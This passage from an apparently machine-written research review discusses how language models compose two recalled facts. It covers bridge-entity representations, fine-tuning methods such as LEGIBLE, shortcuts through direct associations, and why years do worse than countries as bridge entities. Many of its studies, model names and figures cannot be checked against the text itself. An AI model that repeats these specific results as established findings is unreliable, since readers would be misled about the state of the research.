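Here h is the state at the end of the description in the two-hop question, and e is the original model's state at "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". D is 0 when the two states are identical. In Qwen2.5-7B, Shi measured D at layer 24 of 28, around where the processing of later words stops depending on information from the description. Fine-tuning taught the model to name the new country, such as "Japan", but the median distance from h to that country rose from 0.70 to 0.79. After fine-tuning, h was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions. In 25% to 56% of the errors, models answered with the bridge entity itself, such as "Japan"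 when asked for a head of state.

Replacing only this state with one from a sentence that names the bridge entity raised Qwen2.5's accuracy above 50%, so the model still had the second fact and could use it once the entity was represented in a suitable form. This is the best evidence for reuse in a pretrained model, because the sentence that supplied the new state contains no second hop.

Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, is ordinary fine-tuning with an added penalty on the distance D. It reduced D to 0.16 and reached 71% accuracy on 213 two-hop questions, compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. The original model had correctly answered only 54% of the corresponding questions about its own, unaltered facts. About three-quarters of the test questions used descriptions whose wording had not appeared in LEGIBLE's training, and accuracy on those was 69%.

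Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the target. Shi kept everything else the same but pulled the description's state towards the output layer's direction for the entity, which makes the model say the name. Accuracy fell to 22–23% across three models. Pulling the state towards the name's input vector gave 25–27%. This supports Balesni and colleagues' distinction between saying an entity and using it, though the useful form is the one a name has after several layers of processing, not the raw input vector.

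These results also make it less likely that models fail because they lack practice at reasoning. The training method CaKE gives a model exercises that use the new fact. One exercise says that Japan appears on page 6 of a book and asks which page the person's country appears on. In Yao and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, CaKE raised multi-hop accuracy to 57%, compared with 18% for the early-layer editor ROME. But those tests include questions whose final answer is the new fact. Shi found that CaKE scored 27% to 34%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning, when the new fact was the first hop and the second hop was unchanged. The exercises also left the state at the description no closer to the new entity (a distance of 0.82).

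Facts from pretraining may have the same weakness. Shi used LEGIBLE to train Qwen2.5 on facts it already knew. On 203 questions whose second relations were absent from this training, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. LEGIBLE corrected 74% of the 50 questions the model had originally failed. In these cases the model knew both facts and could do the second hop, so the problem was how it represented the bridge entity. LEGIBLE also changes lower layers, so part of the benefit may come from making the bridge entity available sooner.

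### Which layers carry out the second hop

If the second hop reuses the single-fact layers, inserting the named entity's state should help only below those layers. Shi found such a limit in the unedited Qwen2.5. Inserting the state at one of layers 2 to 10 raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%, compared with 34% when the question named the entity, and the effect gradually faded at later layers. This is evidence against a complete second copy in the upper layers. But a state inserted at layer 2 passes through the same layers as a name would, so the result shows only that the single-fact layers can supply the second hop, not that they do so in an ordinary run.

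Insertion stops working well after layer 10, even though later words still use information from the description until about layer 24. The swaps between cities suggest an explanation. In the same model family, Shalev Merin could still change 72% of answers after layer 16 by swapping the whole state at the city's name. Those states came from questions with the same second relation, whereas Shi's came from neutral sentences. After about layer 10, the state may therefore need to contain something specific to the question, such as the country's capital. The model would then be starting the second hop at the description, soon after finding the bridge entity, and the result would move to the final token later. The two experiments used different questions, so this is only a possibility. Inserting "Japan" from a sentence that also mentions capitals would help test it.

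### When upper layers never learn the fact

Training a model from scratch lets researchers control which facts appear as second hops in its training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an 8-layer GPT-2-style model on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-hop questions, but kept 5% of the facts out of the two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions, but accuracy stayed near chance when that fact had appeared only by itself.

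Zhang and colleagues explain this by the different roles layers play in the two tasks. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer, and the layers from about the fifth upwards only turn it into an output. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced this step almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, the lower layers handle the first hop and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, and a linear map fitted this step much less well. Training on single facts never required the upper layers to look up that fact, so they had no usable copy of it. When the researchers trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, supplying the entity and relation as hidden states, performance on these questions improved substantially.

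In this small model, the second hop depends on a separate copy of the fact, which the model acquires only by training on that fact as a second hop. This fits the finding in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that models can memorise single facts almost perfectly and still fail to chain them. Large pretrained models may depend less on a separate copy, because they have far more layers and often resolve the first hop in the first third of them, which leaves more of the layers that recall single facts available for the second hop. Balesni and colleagues' 20% result is also hard to explain if every chain needs its own training, since no training text connected their invented people to the second facts.

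Zhang and colleagues then made reuse possible by giving the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so the model ran one set of layers twice. Accuracy on the questions that had been near chance rose to 97% when the first fact was a practised one and 84% when neither fact was. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%. Because the shared weights had to handle both forms of the bridge entity, training also brought its state at layer 5 closer to the state of the same entity, given by name, at layer 1. The cosine similarity between the two states rose from about 0 to 0.81 (identical directions would give 1).

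The looped transformer that Massoli and colleagues tested on ten-hop chains follows the same principle, running one four-layer block six times. When they replaced the current entity with another, the model gave the answer implied by the new entity in 79% to 99% of cases. The success rate was highest in the first loop, but there, changing random directions by the same amount also produced that answer in 51% of cases. In loops 2 to 5, replacing the entity beat this control by at least 67 percentage points. When the researchers intervened in one of the first four loops, the new answer almost never appeared before the fifth, so the replacement seems to have affected the chain step by step rather than inserting the answer directly.

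They also compared looped and ordinary models on single invented facts. In ordinary models with the same total depth and width, half the information that was eventually readable appeared only after 81% to 88% of the layers. In looped models it appeared after 23% to 65%, which leaves more layers for another hop. This may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra, which is also looped, can answer some of the longer chains.

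Even with shared weights, different hops may use different layers. In Massoli and colleagues' model, one more pass through the block changed the next two entities in the chain in 81% to 98% of cases, and sometimes the third. The model probably needs facts in more than one of its four layers to make two lookups in a single pass, so it may still keep several copies of them inside the block.

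## Direct associations alongside composition

A model doesn't need a second hop if it can get from e1 to the answer without the bridge entity. When asked where the maker of Fanta has its headquarters, it could recall the Coca-Cola Company and then Atlanta, or it could use a direct pathway from Fanta to Atlanta. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph may be another such pathway.

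Suppose a method finds no sign of the Coca-Cola Company in the hidden states, and the model still answers "Atlanta". There are three possible explanations:

- The model memorised this answer, because Fanta and Atlanta often occurred together in its training text.
- The model learned a general mapping from products to cities, which also works for products that it never saw mentioned with a city.
- The model did recall the company, and the method missed it.

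If an engineer edits the model so that another company makes Fanta, we should expect the answer to change only in the last case.

Language models have plenty of opportunity to memorise direct links between the first and last entities of a chain. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, searched Wikipedia for these pairs in 3,000 chains from MQuAKE. More than two-thirds of the pairs occurred together at least once. Twitter and the United States appeared together 35,435 times, while Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump never did. The count for Fanta and Atlanta, 25,834, is suspiciously high and may include words such as "Fantasy". Co-occurrence shows only that a model could have learned a link, so we need evidence from inside the model to tell whether it did.

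### Where the bridge entity shows and where it doesn't

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge entity in 18 tasks that chain two steps. Some tasks chain facts about the world, such as going from a product to its company and then to the company's headquarters. Others use arithmetic, colours, spelling or translation. Each prompt gives ten solved examples and then a new e1. One prompt lists ten book titles, each followed by its author's year of birth, and then *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*. The model has to infer from the examples what the years are.

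These prompts state neither relation, so they contain no descriptive mention. Khandelwal and Pavlick left the relations out to avoid pushing the model towards composition. Their results may therefore overstate how often a model uses the direct pathway when a question spells out both relations.

They measured how strongly the bridge entity appears with vocabulary projections:

B = max over i and ℓ of 1 / rank(i, ℓ)

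Here rank(i, ℓ) is the rank of the first token of e2's name when they project the hidden state at token i after layer ℓ. They search every layer and every token from e1 to the end of the prompt. B is 1 if the bridge entity ranks first anywhere, 0.5 if its best rank is second, and 0.01 if it is hundredth. For tasks whose steps can be done in either order, they also count the intermediate result from the other order.

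The main analysis uses the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and only examples for which it got both single steps and the whole chain right. Twelve tasks had at least ten such examples. Two of them gave opposite results:

- In one task, the model gives the Spanish for a word's opposite, as in "bogus", "authentic", "auténtico". The English opposite shows up clearly in the projections before the Spanish word does.
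- In the other, it gives the birth year of a film's director, as in *Cape Fear*, Martin Scorsese, 1942. The director doesn't show up before the year.

Nearly every example within each of these tasks followed the same pattern. Across all the tasks, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. In four other models, the figure was between 77% and 85%.

The score itself produces some of the split that makes this look like two separate mechanisms. Out of a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, only ranks 3 to 10 fall between the two extremes. A director who ranks 11th counts as very weak, just like one who ranks 100,000th. Geva and colleagues found that attention can extract an attribute that ranks around 1,000th, so a model can still use an entity with a low rank.

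The contrast between antonyms and films is also weaker evidence than it appears. "Authentic" and "auténtico" mean the same thing, so the English word may rank highly in any model that represents the answer in a form shared between languages. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that models retrieve answers in such a form and then express them in the required language. Scorsese and 1942 do not share a meaning, and Scorsese's name also takes several tokens. Barez and colleagues list multi-token concepts as a limitation of vocabulary projections.

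The difference between the arithmetic tasks is harder to explain. Adding 10 and doubling has the same structure as adding 100 and doubling, and the intermediate result is a number in both, but it was detectable in only one of them.

### Either pathway can fail

Taking the direct pathway doesn't seem to change a model's accuracy much. Across tasks, the average strength of the intermediate explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). The intermediate was also present in many cases where the model answered incorrectly. It was weaker overall in those cases than when the model answered correctly, but Khandelwal and Pavlick attribute this mainly to the mix of tasks.

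A larger model may answer more questions correctly without chaining facts more often. The compositionality gap narrowed with size in Llama 3, from 72% to 39%, and in the OLMo 2 family, from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. Either better composition or more direct associations would produce this trend. With an added instruction that stated both steps, the gap narrowed faster with size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. Some of the original gap may therefore reflect difficulty in inferring the task.

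Wrong answers can sometimes show which pathway a model used. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains. The models knew nearly every single fact but correctly answered only 11 to 14 of the combined questions, depending on the model and the wording. They typically erred by giving the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. A model that gives this answer has completed the first hop, even if a projection doesn't detect the bridge entity.

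### One vector from e1 to the answer

Why would the intermediate appear in some tasks and not others? Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model can skip it when a single shift leads from every e1 to its answer:

v(e3) ≈ u(e1) + t

Here u(e1) is the average of the input vectors of e1's tokens, before any layer has processed them. v(e3) is the output layer's vector for the answer's first token, and t is one vector for the whole task. The researchers fitted t on 100 examples, then measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual answer vectors on the rest.

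An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows the idea. Suppose three films and their answers have these vectors:

| Film | u(e1) | v(e3) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 3) | (1, 3) |
| B | (3, 0) | (4, 3) | (1, 3) |
| C | (2, 1) | (3, 4) | (1, 3) |

The shift is (1, 3) each time. For a new film at (2, 0), the model can add this shift to get (3, 3), the vector for the right year, without representing the director.

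A single shift doesn't work for opposites. Suppose "hot" is at (1, 0), "cold" at (−1, 0), "caliente" (hot) at (1, 1) and "frío" (cold) at (−1, 1). Getting from "hot" to "frío" takes a shift of (−2, 1), and getting from "cold" to "caliente" takes (2, 1). The best single compromise is their average, (0, 1), but it takes "hot" to "caliente", which is in the right language but isn't the opposite. The model needs some other step to find the opposite.

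A model can learn a direct mapping of this kind without memorising each answer. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) studies artificial worlds in which each relation is a displacement. If r1 leads from e1 to e2 and r2 leads from e2 to e3, then r1 + r2 leads from e1 to e3, and a model that learns this sum can skip e2. It can do so even if e1 and e3 never occur together in training. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models on the connections of artificial graphs. The models learned vectors for the points that reflected distances of several steps, even between points that never appeared together. This turned a long chain of lookups into something close to a single step. Their evidence comes only from symbolic tasks, so it shows that such a mapping is possible but not that pretrained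 models use one for questions about films.

In Llama 3, the intermediate tended to be weaker in tasks that a single shift fitted well. The table shows how much of the variation between tasks each measure explained.

| Measure of how well the task fits | How the intermediate was read | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One shift from e1 to e3 | Vocabulary projection | 0.65 |
| One linear map from e1 to e3 | Vocabulary projection | 0.52 |
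| One shift from e2 to e3 | Vocabulary projection | 0.51 |
| One shift from e1 to e2 | Vocabulary projection | 0.02 |
| One shift from e1 to e3 | Patchscopes | 0.30 |

The result in the first row also held in the four other models, with r² from 0.61 to 0.75. But each r² is based on about a dozen tasks, and three of those are the same antonym task with different target languages. With 12 independent tasks, an observed r² of 0.65 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9.

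The shift from e2 to e3 predicts the pathway nearly as well as the shift from e1 to e3. This counts against the explanation, because a model that skips e2 wouldn't use a shift that starts there. The fit may depend instead on the kind of answer. Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the first token of "1942" is "194", and most directors' birth years begin with one of a few tokens. If those tokens have similar output vectors, a single shift will produce a vector close to all of them and get a high cosine similarity without identifying the right decade. A stricter test would count how often the predicted vector is closest to the correct answer.

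### Absent or only not found

In an appendix, Khandelwal and Pavlick test whether the intermediates they decoded affect the answer. They copy a hidden state between two tasks that share a first step. For example:

1. The model processes "philosophical" in the German task. Its opposite is "practical", and the answer is "praktisch".
2. The researchers take the hidden state in which the intermediate ranks highest.
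3. They insert this state while the model processes "bogus" in the Spanish task, where the answer should be "auténtico".
4. They check whether "práctico" becomes more likely.

"Práctico" isn't the answer to either prompt, so it should become more likely only if the copied state encodes "practical" and the model then translates it into Spanish.

For antonym examples with a strong intermediate, the score of this mixed answer rose by 0.20 on average. The original answer's score fell by 0.95, and the score of the other prompt's answer ("praktisch") rose by 0.24. These scores are probably reciprocal ranks, since probabilities couldn't fall by 0.95 for one answer and by 0.4 for another, as the scores did here. So the intermediate has some effect, but the insertion mostly suppresses the original answer. "Práctico" might also gain simply because it resembles "praktisch".

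The effects were smaller for the two tasks about products and companies, though larger in examples with a strong intermediate than a weak one. In the arithmetic tasks, the insertion mainly raised the other prompt's answer, so the copied state may have already contained that answer.

This is reasonable evidence that a decoded intermediate can matter, but much weaker evidence that an intermediate is absent when it can't be decoded. The researchers copied states only from runs in which the intermediate ranked first or second. Inserting one of these states into a run with a weak intermediate tested whether that run would respond to a bridge entity from outside, not whether it already had its own. They also used a single layer and position, chosen from runs with strong intermediates. If a model resolves the first hop at a different layer or position, the insertion might have no effect.

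The film task had no such test, because no other task has a first hop from a film to its director. So nobody has checked whether the director affects the answer in the best example of a missing bridge entity.

The Patchscopes check is also inconclusive. Khandelwal and Pavlick report broadly similar patterns with it, but the correlation with geometry fell to an r² of 0.30. They suggest that vocabulary projections are better suited to reading these intermediates. The drop could equally mean that whether an example looks direct depends partly on the method.

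Other work shows how much a projection can miss. In Gemma-3-4B, Zahedi and colleagues could read the state at the city's name 15 layers earlier with the Jacobian lens than with an ordinary projection. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that ordinary projections fail entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Every correct answer from such a model would look direct, because the projection would never detect the intermediate fact.

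A better test for films would be to find the directions that separate directors and swap only those, as Shalev Merin did with countries. If replacing Scorsese with another director changed the model's answer to that director's birth year, then the model was composing and the projection had failed to detect it. If no swap at any layer or position changed the answer, the case for a direct pathway would be much stronger.

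### Answers that survive without the first fact

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* that GPT-2 and TinyLLAMA could still answer two-hop questions after the researchers deleted the first hop. *Layer-Order Inversion* cites this result as evidence against the view that models always work through the hops in order.

But Yao and colleagues deleted the first hop's words from the prompt, leaving e1 and the second relation, and didn't remove the fact from the model. Biran and colleagues made the same kind of change with the prompt "The spouse of 'Imagine' is". A model that answers "Yoko Ono" may have a direct link from "Imagine" to Ono, or it may still recall Lennon, the obvious person to connect with both "Imagine" and "spouse".

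Yao and colleagues illustrate the effect with one case and don't say how often it occurred. They found it much weaker in a model with alignment training. As a rough idea of the scale, Biran and colleagues' filter, which also tested prompts without e1, removed 10% to 14% of their questions. Benchmarks designed to exclude shortcuts remove such questions too.

Yao and colleagues also point out that language sometimes merges two relations into one. The language spoken in a person's hometown is usually their mother tongue, and a model can learn someone's mother tongue as a single fact. The model can then answer a two-hop question about that language by recalling just that fact.

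To remove the fact itself, researchers have to change the weights. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, used unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular facts. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on multi-hop questions that depended on at least one of those facts. With one method, the results were:

| What the researchers tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
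| The unlearned facts | 99.2% | 66.8% |
| Multi-hop questions that need them | 98.1% | 90.0% |
| Other multi-hop questions | 98.3% | 95.4% |

The model kept two-thirds of the facts it was supposed to unlearn, which may be partly why multi-hop answers seem to survive well. The percentages also overstate how well the model answers, because they are based on the ranks of the correct answer's tokens. Even before unlearning, its written answers overlapped with the correct ones by only 29% on average. The unlearned fact could be at any point in the chain, so these results don't isolate the first hop.

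Ju and colleagues changed facts in GPT-J and LLaMA-2-7B instead of removing them, then counted cases in which a model gave the new answer to every single-hop question but the old answer to the multi-hop one. Across three editing methods, this happened for at least one of three phrasings in 15% to 24% of cases. The models gave the old answer to more of the phrasings when the first and last entities occurred together more often, as we would expect if the models had memorised a link between them.

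That is the best evidence here for memorised answers in pretrained models, but an old answer can survive an edit for other reasons. The edit may not apply when the prompt describes an entity instead of naming it, or later layers may store another copy of the old fact. Entities that often occur together are also likely to be well known, and facts about well-known entities may be harder to edit.

Ju and colleagues then tried to erase the links for pairs that occurred together more than ten times by zeroing the MLP neurons that contributed most to the original multi-hop answer. This cut the share of cases in which the old answer survived by 7 to 10 percentage points in LLaMA-2-7B and by under 4 points in GPT-J. The share with a correct new answer changed little, with changes ranging from a drop of about 1 point to a gain of about 3. Since the chosen neurons supported the old answer, zeroing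 them should weaken it whichever pathway produced it.

### How much each pathway contributes

A model can use both pathways at once. The output layer adds up evidence from the residual stream, so Atlanta can get some support through the Coca-Cola Company and some directly from Fanta. Either pathway may be enough to produce the answer alone, so one may have contributed even if removing it doesn't change the answer.

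Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, measured two routes in a related problem. In the prompt "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the year can affect the answer by changing how the model represents Ronaldo, or the final token can attend to the year directly. They blocked attention to the year on one route, both, or neither. For each condition they measured the margin, which is the correct team's score before softmax minus that of a team from another year.

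In three of four models, the gains from the separate routes added up to within 5% of the gain from both together; in the fourth, the sum was 7% below it. Both routes helped on 73% to 82% of the questions where at least one did. The route through the person supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain when the relation was a political or other position held, but 20% to 46% when it was a sports team.

Both pathways in a two-hop question start from e1, so blocking attention won't separate them. Researchers would instead have to split the hidden state at e1 into the part that represents the bridge entity and everything else, then swap each part separately. Suppose we swap parts between a question about Fanta and the same question about the Big Mac, whose maker, McDonald's, is based in Chicago. The margins below are invented, and each is Atlanta's score minus Chicago's.

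| Company part | Everything else | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola | Fanta | 8 |
| McDonald's | Fanta | 2 |
| Coca-Cola | Big Mac | 5 |
| McDonald's | Big Mac | −2 |

Swapping the company lowers the margin by 6 when the rest comes from Fanta and by 7 when it comes from the Big Mac, an average of 6.5. Swapping the rest lowers it by 3 or 4, an average of 3.5. The two averages add up to the full drop of 10, so the compositional pathway contributes 65% and the direct pathway 35%. Neither swap alone changes the answer from Atlanta to Chicago, so counting only changed answers would suggest that neither pathway matters.

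The calculation is accurate only if the split is. If the company part also contains "Atlanta", some of the direct pathway will count as composition. Some composition will count as direct if the company part leaves out some of the model's information about Coca-Cola. One check is to make the same swap but ask for the company's chief executive. If the answer changes to the head of McDonald's, the swapped part must contain more than a city.

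## Which bridge entities and relations succeed

A model that can compose two facts when the bridge entity is a country may fail when it is a year. To compare types of question fairly, researchers leave out questions for which the model lacks one of the facts. Latent composability is the share of the remaining two-hop questions that the model answers correctly without writing any steps:

latent composability = N(both facts and two-hop answer correct) / N(both facts correct)

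It equals 100% minus the compositionality gap. The table gives invented results for one model.

| | Country as bridge | Year as bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 50 |
| Model knows both facts | 40 | 20 |
| Model knows both facts and gets the two-hop answer right | 32 | 1 |
| Model lacks a fact but gets the two-hop answer right | 3 | 4 |

Latent composability is 32/40, or 80%, for countries and 1/20, or 5%, for years. The seven correct answers in the last row don't count, because the model probably guessed them or used a direct association. Pooling the two types gives 33/60, or 55%. If the model had known both facts for 20 country questions and 40 year questions, the same two rates would give 18/60, or 30%. A dataset's overall rate therefore depends on its mix of types.

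The measure removes ignorance of the facts, but not lucky guesses or direct associations.

### The 52 types in TwoHopFact

In Yang and colleagues' results, the evidence for composition is uneven across individual types. Neither of their tests checks whether the answer is right, so they did not measure latent composability.

A country is the bridge entity in six of the 52 types, and those six make up just over 1% of the prompts. The bridge is a real person in 23 types and a company, university or other organisation in 16. In the other seven, it is a city, novel, film or fictional character. It is never a year or a number. We can therefore learn almost nothing about countries, and nothing about years, from the averages for the whole dataset.

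The table shows the peak pass rates for three types that did well.

| Type of question | Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President of the country with a given anthem | First hop, entity swap | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| President of the country with a given anthem | First hop, relation swap | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| President of the country with a given anthem | Second hop | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
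| Founder of a person's undergraduate university | Second hop | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Anthem of the country with a given capital | Both hops, entity swap | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Anthem of the country with a given capital | Both hops, relation swap | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For comparison, the second-hop rate for all prompts peaked at 0.61 to 0.65. Two of these three types have a country as the bridge entity. (Yang and colleagues' example of the last type identifies the country by its president instead of its capital, but the bridge is still a country.) The first type has only 38 prompts, so a single prompt changes its rate by almost three percentage points. Each figure is also the highest across all layers, which favours small types because their rates vary more by chance. The university type, with 1,122 prompts, is less affected, and it shows that bridge entities other than countries can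 also do well.

The 70B model showed signs of composition in more types than the two smaller models. With entity swaps, seven types passed the threshold for both hops in the 7B model, three in the 13B model and twelve in the 70B model. With relation swaps, the numbers were three, three and nine.

Some types also contain questions that don't need two hops. One prompt asks who founded the organisation led by Vasily Levanov, and the answer is Levanov, so a model can copy the name from the question. Another asks which country the president of Somalia was born in, and the answer is Somalia. A third asks who created the main character of *I Capture the Castle*, which amounts to asking who wrote the novel. Types may therefore differ in how many of their questions allow shortcuts, as well as in how well models compose the facts.

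### Countries and years in SOCRATES

Balesni and colleagues ruled out such shortcuts by fine-tuning models on invented facts, but models often handle facts from fine-tuning differently from those they learned in pretraining. SOCRATES, a dataset from November 2024, uses real facts and is designed to exclude the shortcuts. For example, a shortcut could let a model answer "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" without recalling the bridge entity, 1984. The answer is the United States, and plenty of text mentions Johansson together with that country because she is American.

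SOCRATES excludes questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training text. It also excludes cases in which a model could guess a common answer or use only part of the question. These exclusions make direct associations less likely but can't eliminate them. Outsiders can't search all the training text of models such as GPT-4o, and a model can in principle learn a direct mapping between two entities that never occurred together.

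The best models of the time reached a latent composability of 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Missing knowledge can't explain this gap, because the measure counts only questions for which the model knows both facts. Models did much better when they could write out their reasoning.

The researchers also found a representation of the bridge entity inside models more often for question types with higher latent composability. This suggests that some of the trouble with years arises before the second hop, because the model either doesn't work out the year or doesn't represent it in a recognisable form. However, a method for reading these representations may be better at detecting countries. The usual Patchscopes prompt, for example, favours them.

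### Numbers as bridge entities in newer models

Tests from January 2026 gave newer models questions in which the bridge entity is usually a number. Each question starts from a fact with a whole number as its answer, such as an element's atomic number or someone's age at death. It then uses that number to pick out something else, for example:

- the element with that atomic number
- the US state that was that many places down the list to join the Union
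- the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Academy Award in 1900 plus that number

Longer chains continue from there, for instance to the state's motto or the day of the month on which the winner was born. The facts in a chain are mostly unrelated, so a direct association is unlikely. The dataset also leaves out descriptions that work almost as names. For example, "the 17th US president" is so commonly used to introduce Andrew Johnson that a model may recall him as directly as it would from his name. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

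The model had to give the answer immediately. A response counted as wrong if anything other than a stock phrase such as "the answer is" came before the answer. In some runs, the prompt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

| Model and prompt | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
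| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. These figures include questions whose individual facts the model may not have known, so missing knowledge could explain some of the failures. Missing knowledge probably matters little for the newer Claude models, because Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly but did worse than Opus 4 on the multi-hop questions.

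The Gemini results are somewhat less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. The researcher who ran the tests started the model's reply for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning could have gone unreported, but the researcher put the chance that this greatly inflated the results at a bit less than 10%. Gemini's poor results on longer chains support this judgement, because a model that was writing out hidden steps should have had little trouble with one more. A three-hop question contains two compositions, so if each succeeded independently 60% of the time, Gemini would get 36% of three-hop questions right, close to the actual 34%. The same calculation predicts about 22% for four hops, but all the models were at or near chance on those.

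Repeating the question several times helped about as much as adding filler. A repeat lets the model read the starting entity again after it has seen the whole question. Filler contains no such information, so its effect is more surprising. It adds positions at which the model can compute, but no layers, so a bridge entity that the model finds in a late layer still can't go back through the early layers. The model must therefore already have had enough layers for the questions it answers correctly only with filler. The extra positions may have given it more chances to find the bridge entity early enough, but nobody has traced what happens at those positions.

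Accuracy also depended on the type of fact, but differently for the two models. On a set restricted to two-hop questions that end in a US state or an element, which the researcher expected models to recall more easily, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. The researcher tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, which this set leaves out. If so, the ranking of easy and hard types differs between models. However, the worked examples in the prompt also changed, so the question types may not explain the whole difference.

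The published examples fit that explanation. They include ten three-hop questions that Gemini got right and ten that it got wrong. Nine of the 20 identify an award winner by year, such as the winner of the physics Nobel Prize in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of iodine, and Gemini got eight of those right. It failed all four questions that use the number of an Academy Awards ceremony. The other seven depend on the order in which states joined the Union, and it got five of them wrong. The researcher saw no strong pattern in the examples, and 20 questions are too few to establish one. Still, the eight correct answers suggest that a year can serve as a bridge entity in a model about a year newer than those behind the 5% figure.

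The newest results on recalled facts are from the informal test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which also included OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One question asked for a physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. Astra was always right and Sol never was. When the question instead described the drink using the flag of its country of origin, Astra was still always right and Sol was right 5% of the time. In the chain that starts from Belgrade, the last bridge entity is the number of letters in a surname. Astra always completed this chain, and Sol completed it in 30% of attempts.

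Across all 24 questions, Astra never did worse than Sol. The author wrote the questions by hand and picked the most instructive ones, so these percentages aren't comparable to the 80% and 5% from SOCRATES. But they show that a number is no longer an obstacle in itself for the best models.

### Possible reasons for the difference between types

Countries did much better than years in 2024, and there are several possible explanations. Two fail for simple reasons, and researchers have only partly tested most of the others.

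Models may handle common entities better. Morand and colleagues found that the names of common entities are easier to decode from a hidden state, which may explain why a model does better with France than with a little-known company. But overall frequency can't explain a gap as large as 80% against 5%, because "1984" is also very common in text. How often an entity appears as the subject of a fact may matter more. Writers often state facts about France, but they usually mention a year only to date an event. Testing this explanation would require counting such uses and comparing the counts with latent composability.

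The number of possible values is an even worse explanation. There are about 200 countries, but the Summer Olympics have taken place in only about 30 years. If a small range made the first hop easier, years should have done better than countries in that question. A small range does make guessing easier, which is one reason to compare every result with a baseline.

Years may instead be hard because they resemble each other. Most text reveals many differences between France and Japan, such as language, location and food, but few between 1984 and 1985. A hidden state might therefore specify the mid-1980s without specifying the year. The digits in Shalev Merin's arithmetic experiments were hard to read for a similar reason, although the models were given those digits in the question and did not have to recall them. Llama 3 could add to the difficulty by splitting years into tokens, because the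 first token identifies only the decade.

Models may also be able to produce a number without having it in a form that supports another lookup. The best behavioural evidence for this comes from the January 2026 tests. When asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and someone's age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, it was right only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. Opus 4.5 almost always names the correct element when the prompt gives the atomic number, so not knowing the last fact doesn't explain its errors.

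This fits the distinction Balesni and colleagues drew between representing an entity as an output and representing it as an input. But the harder question also needs one more step after the addition, and the model may not have enough layers left to do it. Inserting the state for a written number, as Shi did for countries, could distinguish between the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small model represents an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it. They took a two-hop question, replaced the model's state for the bridge entity with its state for the same entity reached from a different first fact, and checked whether the answer stayed correct. Early in training it usually did not, so the model's representation of the entity still depended on the first fact. Replacements from facts used in two-hop training questions began to work first, at about the time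 the model learned to answer new questions built from such facts. Replacements from other facts began to work later, as accuracy improved on questions that start from those facts.

The same swap could be tested on years in a pretrained model. The state for Johansson's birth year, 1984, would replace the state for the release year of a film from 1984. If the model still names the host of that year's Olympics, it treats 1984 as a single entity. If the swap works for countries but not for years, that would be good evidence for this explanation.

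Experiments by Shi and by Biran and colleagues give the timing of the first hop the most causal support as a general reason for failure, but neither study compared countries with years. Timing differs between types of bridge entity: Zahedi and colleagues could read US states in much earlier layers than countries. If years appear even later than countries, that could explain the poor results for years, but this is a guess until someone measures it.

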